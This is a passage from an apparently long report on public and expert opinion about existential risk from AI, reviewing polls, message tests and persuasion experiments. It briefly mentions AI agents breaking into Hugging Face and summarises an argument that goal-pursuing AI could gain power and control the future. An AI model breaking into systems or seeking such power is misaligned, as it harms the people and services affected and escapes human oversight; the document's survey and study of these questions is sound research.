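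Field's least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety, but the AI Impacts figures suggest that unfamiliarity isn't the main reason for their lack of concern. If it were, AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject should have given lower probabilities than everyone else, but their median was the same. However, the two surveys measured different things, since someone can think hard about dangerous machines without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

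In the AI Impacts survey, some of the researchers who put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 5% said they couldn't remember thinking about the subject before. Someone who gives such a disaster a 5% chance, works in the field that might cause it, and can't remember considering it fits the definition of complacency better than any sceptic does. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. He meant this as a reason to distrust the results, but if he is right, it also supports the charge that researchers haven't studied the risk properly, whether their estimates are high or low.

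For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that machines might come to improve themselves repeatedly, but disagreed about when this might happen and what governments should do about it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who profit from AI are the most likely to dismiss its dangers, although it fits the suspicion that they exaggerate what their products will do.

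In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk. The surveys don't include such explanations of how people act on their estimates. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented.

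Most researchers now think society should give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI. The share was 48% in the 2016 survey, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and 72% by December 2024. Researchers lose nothing by saying so, and some might gain from the extra funding. They could lose a great deal from a slowdown, and they are evenly divided about the pace of development. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and wants to speed up may have concluded that the benefits justify the risk, or may never have connected the two answers. AI Impacts could distinguish these people by asking them to explain the combination.

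## What opinion polls show about the public

By mid-September 2026, Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings about the dangers of AI had made the news, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Several organisations polled the public about AI over the next two weeks. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. However, someone can follow that news without learning why anyone thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous.

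### Belief in September 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans surveyed were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September.

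Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults CBS and YouGov polled from 16 to 18 September worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

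In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, the same share, 73%, feared that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone worried only about scams or lost jobs could agree with that, so the result is weak evidence of belief in existential risk.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question only asked which concerned them more, so the 52% may fear agents as well. When University College London asked AI researchers for their greatest worry, more of them named harmful use by humans than autonomous agents.

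Americans seem readier to believe the warnings than to trust the people who give them. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples are alike, at least a quarter of Americans think these leaders are sincere about extinction and still don't trust them. People may believe an executive they distrust when he says his product is dangerous, because he seems to have little to gain by saying so.

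Politics makes some difference, though most voters on each side see a threat. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Three years earlier, the gap was reversed. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 70% of Trump's 2020 voters called AI a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the reversal is large enough to suggest a real change. Trump's dismissal of the danger as president may have contributed.

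Recent polls from other countries are scarcer. In Russia, the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. (The newspaper gives the total for "justified" as more than 60%, but its own figures add up to 59%.) Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. Americans show the opposite pattern. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found more concern about AI's development among people under 30 than among those of 60 or over, according to the Los Angeles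 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). An explanation of dismissal based on age, such as the idea that the young have grown used to the technology, could therefore fit only one of the two countries.

### "Could", "moderate risk" and "likely"

Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% are compatible, and neither shows that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. People can be concerned about something very unlikely if it would be bad enough, as many parents are about strangers abducting their children. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" presumably thinks the chance is more than remote, and someone who calls an outcome likely should think its probability is above 50%.

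Suppose 100 people answer all three kinds of question. The numbers of people in this table fit the two polls, but the probabilities are invented:

| People | Chance they give that AI destroys humanity | Concerned that it could? | At least a moderate risk? | Likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 26 | 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1% | Yes | No | No |
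| 27 | Almost zero | No | No | No |
| Total answering yes | | 73 | 63 | 17 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that 73% of these people are worried about extinction, or that 83% think it unlikely. Halima, who puts the chance at 5%, would belong to both groups. So would the person in the middle of the table, whose estimate is also 5%, the same as the median estimate Americans gave Coleman and colleagues for extinction from any cause this century. Real respondents use such words less consistently. One may call a 1% chance of extinction "significant" because so much is at stake, while another may reserve the word for a chance of one in three.

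In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but that the public considered catastrophe unlikely.

The choice of cut-off matters as much as the wording. Quinnipiac's figure falls from 73% to 38% if we count only "very concerned" answers, and Politico's falls from 63% to 37% if we drop "moderate" ones. Just over a third of Americans therefore give a strong answer to each question, which is probably a better estimate of firm belief than either headline figure.

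Even some of the strong answers are hard to take literally. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That is a far gloomier view than most AI safety researchers express. Some respondents surely mean it, but others may be thinking of a very distant future, or may have picked the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI.

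Differences in wording also make it risky to compare polls from different years. In May 2023, Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54% chose "threaten" and 31% "help". The 19-point gap between that 54% and the 73% of 2026 does not show that belief rose, because the older question was about what AI *will* do and made people choose between harm and benefit, while the newer one was only about whether they were concerned about what it *could* do. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's found that 61% of 4,415 adults saw risks to humanity, but as HotHardware pointed out, it left people to decide what those risks were. Only a repeated question can measure change. Reuters/Ipsos repeated one on whether AI is having a negative impact on society, and the share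 who said it was rose just three points between August and September 2026.

### A study that found little fear

In March 2026, six months before these polls, a headline stated nearly the opposite. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of 402 people in the United States. Most of them disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and their views of AI leaned favourable overall.

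A journal had only just published the research, but Guingrich and Graziano had collected their answers in June 2023, and they limited their conclusion to "this moment in time". The age of the data can't fully explain the result, because the two polls that found majorities seeing a threat to humanity dated from May 2023.

The statements were stronger than the pollsters' questions, so a person who thinks AI might well cause a disaster could still deny worrying that it *will* take over the world. The participants were also unusual. Guingrich and Graziano recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most were between 25 and 44, and none was over 65. People who were more at ease with new technology held more favourable views of AI, and regular Prolific users are probably more at ease with it than most people. Half of the participants had also just spent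 at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. The study is decent evidence that in 2023 few people of this kind expected a robot takeover, but it is very weak evidence about the general public in 2026.

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, compared concern about superintelligence with other worries about AI. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence ranked below these more familiar problems, but its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as was the average for every other item except the possible suffering of AI systems.

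These ratings also suggest reading the larger polls with caution. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between any two items was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A question about superintelligence therefore partly measures how someone feels about AI as a whole. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may have been expressing dislike of chatbots, data centres or technology billionaires, and might have agreed with almost any criticism of AI.

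Before they saw the list, 55% of participants said they were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Of the whole sample, 43% worried more about society than about themselves, and 2.4% worried more about themselves. Someone thinking mainly of extinction should worry about both roughly equally, since it would kill them along with everyone else. Most of the 43% were presumably thinking of something else, such as misinformation.

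### How high AI ranks among other problems

Asking people about AI brings it to mind, so their answers can't show how often they think of it unprompted. The polling company Gallup avoids this by asking an open question. In July, its wording was "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026).

*Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% of Americans named the government or political leadership as a top concern, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. AI was not among these four, so fewer than 8% can have named it. The poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the September warnings. But in September, 31% still named some kind of economic problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

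Between March and October 2025, Gallup also asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries about the most important problem in their own country. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) adds that the United States was one of nine countries to put politics first. People outside the United States therefore also give AI low priority, including in countries where politics is not the top concern.

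The Seismic survey is especially useful because it measured concern and priority in the same people. Around 60% of respondents in the five countries were concerned about loss of control, yet they ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. This result suits Trippenbach and colleagues, who use it to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but Gallup, which makes no such argument, found similar results.

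AI looks more important when a poll includes it in a list of issues. From 8 to 12 October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the congressional elections. EconoTimes reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so people could evidently name several issues, and AI could reach 35% without being many people's first choice.

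A stricter question would probably have produced a lower figure, as it did for Iran. In Gallup's October survey, 47% of registered voters called the situation there extremely important to their vote, while 64% of adults had put the war among their most important issues. Gallup also found that 30% considered the construction of data centres extremely important. But data centres are mostly a local issue involving electricity and land, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in the November elections, but their answers don't necessarily reflect views about superintelligence.

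Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears is the most striking exception to AI's low ranking. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that the university questioned 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April 2026. Of these, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared that it would hurt the economy, the seventh. Corrupt officials ranked first, at 61.1%. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), this was the first time AI had reached the top ten.

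The survey had never asked specifically about AI before, so the result can't show that the fear has grown. The rankings are also imprecise, because only 2.2 percentage points separate third place from seventh, and a sample of this size has a margin of error of about three points. Fear of AI's effect on politics ranked above fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill by a tenth of a point. People can also fear many things without wanting the government to deal with them first. The AI fears near the top of the list concerned politics and the economy, not human survival.

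People can give AI risk a low priority without being complacent. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' studies put the chance of extinction well below the level at which they thought preventing it should come first, so by that standard someone who ranks health care above AI is being consistent. The 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to understand. If they meant it, we would expect at least that many people to name AI as the country's most important problem, but in February fewer than half as many did. Gallup would need to ask the same people its open question to find out whether the summer's events had closed that gap.

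### Slower, but ahead of China

Americans have wanted slower AI development for at least three years. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that year's Axios Harris poll, in which respondents chose whether companies should get AI right even if that slowed them down, or move fast and risk mistakes. The table compares the results of both polls with those of the newer ones.

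| Poll | More caution | Less caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023 | 72% slow down | 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 77% slower but right | 23% faster despite errors |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 55% call slowing down good | 13% call it bad |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | At most 23% |
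| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The public is much more cautious than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' last survey, who were evenly divided about the pace of AI development. But the size of the majority depends on the choices people get. The Axios Harris poll found 77% support for caution, largely because few people would say that companies should rush and make mistakes. When Public First asked people to choose between continuing development and pausing it because AI was already "good enough", nearly half chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, and only 30% wanted to stop, even temporarily. Many people who choose a pause when the alternative is to carry on would probably settle for a slowdown. CBS concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

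Some of this support may be weak. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of respondents weren't sure whether a slowdown would be good or bad, or didn't answer. In the Politico poll, 22% didn't know whether they wanted a pause. People also give up nothing when they tell a pollster that they support safety rules. However, when Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favour.

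A slowdown might also mean losing ground to China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing one. CBS found that Americans also want their country to develop AI faster than China does. AP-NORC let people rate each aim separately. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so at least a quarter must have said both.

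People who want the United States both to slow down and to stay ahead of China may be consistent. A country with a lead can slow down somewhat and keep it, and both countries could agree to slow down together. If neither is possible, people will have to choose. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked them to, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. This suggests that most people would choose safety, but hardly anyone objects to "safely and responsibly". A tougher question would be whether the United States should slow down even if China overtook it as a result.

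Voters who want a slowdown also have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

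## Experiments on messages and arguments

To find out what changes people's minds, researchers assign them at random to read different texts and then compare their answers. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them probably comes from the texts. A poll can't show this because it only records what people currently think. Only some of the best-known studies of messages about AI assigned people at random, and the others support weaker conclusions.

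### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Critics such as Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

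Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in subject but not in writing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be.

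The catastrophe headlines made people more fearful of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was too small to remain statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These increases were modest, and the question was ambiguous. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this wording mixed the likelihood of a harm with its impact.

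Worry about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, ratings of how significant present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that favours the critics, and after correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not replicate the drop and found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

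So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each outcome separately, so they never had to choose between them as legislators and newspaper editors do. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

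Participants thought catastrophes less likely than present harms but rated the two about equally significant if they happened. This less prominent result may matter more for complacency. Perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale, which left no room to rate extinction higher. But if participants did consider the two equally significant, they would have little reason to prioritize a small chance of catastrophe over near-certain misinformation.

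The experiments therefore show only a weak change in belief, the second of the four steps. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would have been evidence about action, but the article's main text does not report the petition results.

### Which messages people pick

The Seismic Foundation wanted to know which messages would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely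 to.

Suppose that Halima, the pharmacist, takes the survey and one of her questions looks like this. The messages are invented.

| Message | Theme | Halima's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take the first job your son applies for | Jobs | Most |
| Chatbots are befriending children while parents sleep | Children | |
| AI could teach a terrorist to make a virus | Weapons of mass destruction | |
| AI could escape our control and end humanity | Existential risk | Least |

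Four messages form six pairs, and her two choices show which message she ranks higher in five of them. She ranks the jobs message above the other three, and the children and weapons messages above the one about existential risk, but the order of children and weapons remains unknown. Over 15 questions, each person sees each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample sees it about 3,500 times. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as "most" minus the number of times they picked it as "least", divided by the number of times they saw it. A message picked as "most" 1,200 times and as "least" 500 times out of 3,500 would score +0.2, and one picked equally often as each would score zero.

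Forcing a choice prevents people from giving everything a high mark, as many do with ratings. It also makes Halima compare dangers she might never have compared before.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and people were more likely to reject those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

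These scores only compare the messages with one another. If Halima were 60% likely to sign a petition after the jobs message and 45% likely after the one about extinction, she would make the same choices as if the figures were 4% and 1%. So extinction messages could work quite well, or none of the 18 messages could work at all. Trippenbach and colleagues showed that existential risk was less appealing than five other themes, but they go too far when they conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

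Nobody in the survey had to sign anything, either, and people are poor judges of what they would do. The foundation's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who picks the jobs message 15 times may respond to it by retraining rather than by signing anything.

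With only three messages to a theme, one bad sentence can also lower the average considerably. The mental health theme would have scored around zero without a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, which did very poorly. Better writing might have helped the existential risk messages too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme of a message generally mattered more than its style. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both concern death on a huge scale. People may find it easier to picture a weapon, and someone using it, than a machine that nobody controls. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that worries about global security were a factor, since they were already high that month.

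Seismic is a campaign organisation, which affects how far its study can be trusted. It has good reason to want accurate results, because inaccurate ones would lead it to spend money on messages that don't work. But in the same paper it argues for campaigning on everyday harms, and it attributes the low score of existential risk to fear of death and similar biases, which the test didn't measure. It admits that it has no direct evidence that these biases affect how people think about AI.

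It also recommends two audiences from the foundation's earlier survey in five countries. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, more affluent and more worried about society. Seismic picked them largely because they vote, sign petitions and already worry about AI. That makes them sensible people to approach, but the message test results don't show how either group responded.

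The test recorded preferences at a single moment, so it can't show that any of the four steps changed. At most, it suggests which subjects might lead people to pressure politicians, whether or not they believe in the existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such pressure will produce general safety rules, like testing before release, that also reduce that risk. They concede that it might produce only parental controls.

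### Why people reject a warning

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample the same question and had people explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed, or somewhat more than 300 people. Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations into themes, and some people gave more than one reason.

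| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Many of the people who raised it rejected the statement's ranking of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some named climate change, which the statement left out. They might still support a law on AI safety, so disagreeing with the statement didn't necessarily mean disbelieving in the risk. Younger people were more likely to raise this objection (43%, compared with 28% of older people), but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and it needs repeating.

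The people who said "not yet" mostly treated this as a complete answer, without explaining why a danger that doesn't exist today needs no preparation today. They may have had reasons they didn't write down. Andrew Ng gave one such reason when he said nobody knew how to work on the problem productively. Others thought a program can only do what someone has told it to do, which is a misunderstanding of how developers train modern AI. Correcting that misunderstanding might change some minds, but Rethink Priorities didn't try correcting it.

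Very few people mentioned science fiction. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the public dismisses the risk of extinction because of films, since people often don't know where their opinions come from. A man who has absorbed the idea from *The Terminator* that killer robots are fantasy would probably just write that AI won't cause extinction.

### Arguments, experts and a piece about music

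Campaigners usually assume that a good argument will persuade more people than a bad one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleague Nathan Young came across a problem with that assumption when they tested ten arguments for existential risk on the American public. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets them out. One, about "competent non-aligned agents", runs as follows:

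- People will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves.
- Nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare.
- Developers will make the systems highly capable, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
- AI will therefore control the future and steer it away from what is good for people.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), participants first estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially powerless. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. The survey introduced an eleventh text, like the other ten, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

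In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. Estimates averaged 24%, and the ten real arguments raised them by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about one time in 15, so the arguments probably had some effect, though a very small one.

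Participants rated the text about music production the third most compelling of the eleven, above most of the arguments about human extinction, which suggests they weren't paying close attention to the reasoning. On the more important measure, how much it raised estimates, the text came third from last. One participant rated an argument fairly highly and then cut his or her estimate from 26% to zero.

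An early version of the survey listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Newspaper articles about AI risk usually include counterarguments, so the early version may be closer to how people ordinarily encounter the arguments.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people having bad aims, getting hold of catastrophic tools, or being unable to keep up with events. Arguments about hostile or superior machines did less well, and the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners constantly use, came last. But each text had only about 45 readers, far too few to rank effects this small, and Grace called the survey "small and scrappy". Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in a larger study. Among their messages on jobs and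 children, those that described a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus.

AI researchers respond differently to expert names, or at least say they do. Field randomly assigned experts in his survey to one of four short readings: a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article that did not discuss existential risk. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible, but none of the readings produced a statistically significant change in beliefs. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a change as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

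Some of the experts explained in their comments why the reading hadn't persuaded them. One said that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence. Like LeCun, the first expert doubted that the trend would continue, and someone who understands exponential growth can still doubt that.

Gates and Burns (2022) heard similar complaints in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study with about 28 researchers picked at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. Each participant spent about three and a half hours going through eight introductions to AI safety, some of them talks, and scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and their least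 favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In general they preferred technical material by people in their own field and disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear.

Everyone read the texts in the same order and knew who had written them, so Carlsmith's may have been rated lower because of its place in the order or because he isn't a machine-learning researcher. Vael Gates's own talk ranked second in a study that Gates ran. The two least popular introductions, by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, were also among the most direct about existential risk. A gentler text may be popular because its readers have to accept less. Gates and Burns didn't measure beliefs before and after, so their ratings can help someone choose a text that researchers will finish, but not necessarily one that will persuade them.

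None of these studies tested legislators, and even surveys of legislators are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports only one known earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI. That study covered 690 local officials and concentrated on technologies such as self-driving cars. A campaign that writes to members of Congress is therefore mostly guessing, based on what works on the public.

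### Newcomers change most

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

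Before the event, people already put the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similar at 50.5% on average, and afterwards at 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer at all. The changes depended heavily on how much people had heard about the subject before:

| Had heard about the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
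| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row amounts to two people, so it shows only that the experts weren't persuaded. The pattern in the other rows could mean that the arguments themselves had an effect, since people who already knew them had less to learn, or that newcomers simply deferred to a confident speaker. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most, after about an hour with one side's leading advocate.

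Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. This is a change at the third step, but the measure is lenient because people could agree without ranking AI above anything else. Coleman and colleagues had much less success when they made people divide resources between preventing human extinction and addressing everyday problems.

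The event had no control group, so nobody knows how far the answers would have moved without the talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Those who stayed had just heard the speaker argue that everyone might die, and may have felt they ought to raise their answers. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

A better-controlled study of other dangers found the same pattern among newcomers. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about their circumstances, drafts a plausible beginning, works out how events would affect them and suggests continuations as they type. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding, and in the other,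 about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a professionally written story, and another used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites compared with reading the professional story. Support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with irrelevant writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to rule out chance. People can evidently feel that a problem is closer to their own lives without changing their minds about what the government should do.

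Participants who knew little about science funding became noticeably more supportive of it after writing their story, while the opinions of those who knew more hardly changed. Many people may never have formed an opinion about AI risk, as with satellite security, while others may already have one, as with science funding. If so, someone like Owen, who has heard of the danger but never thought about it, should be easier to persuade than his neighbour the software engineer. That gives some support for calling his lack of concern complacency. It also means that his new opinion might be easy to change back, and Kestin and Soares asked their audience only once more, straight after the event.

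Ashkinaze and colleagues' method would be a good test of the claim that people ignore superintelligence because it has no connection with their lives. Researchers could ask Owen to write about losing control of AI as it would happen in his town, then see whether he ranks it higher among the country's problems.

### Months of debate between forecasters

Perhaps people need longer than the seconds it takes to read a headline or the hour that Soares's event lasted. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a tournament for 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on AI and other dangers to humanity. They made estimates alone, debated them in teams and then revised them. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.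 Because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, it also rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say.

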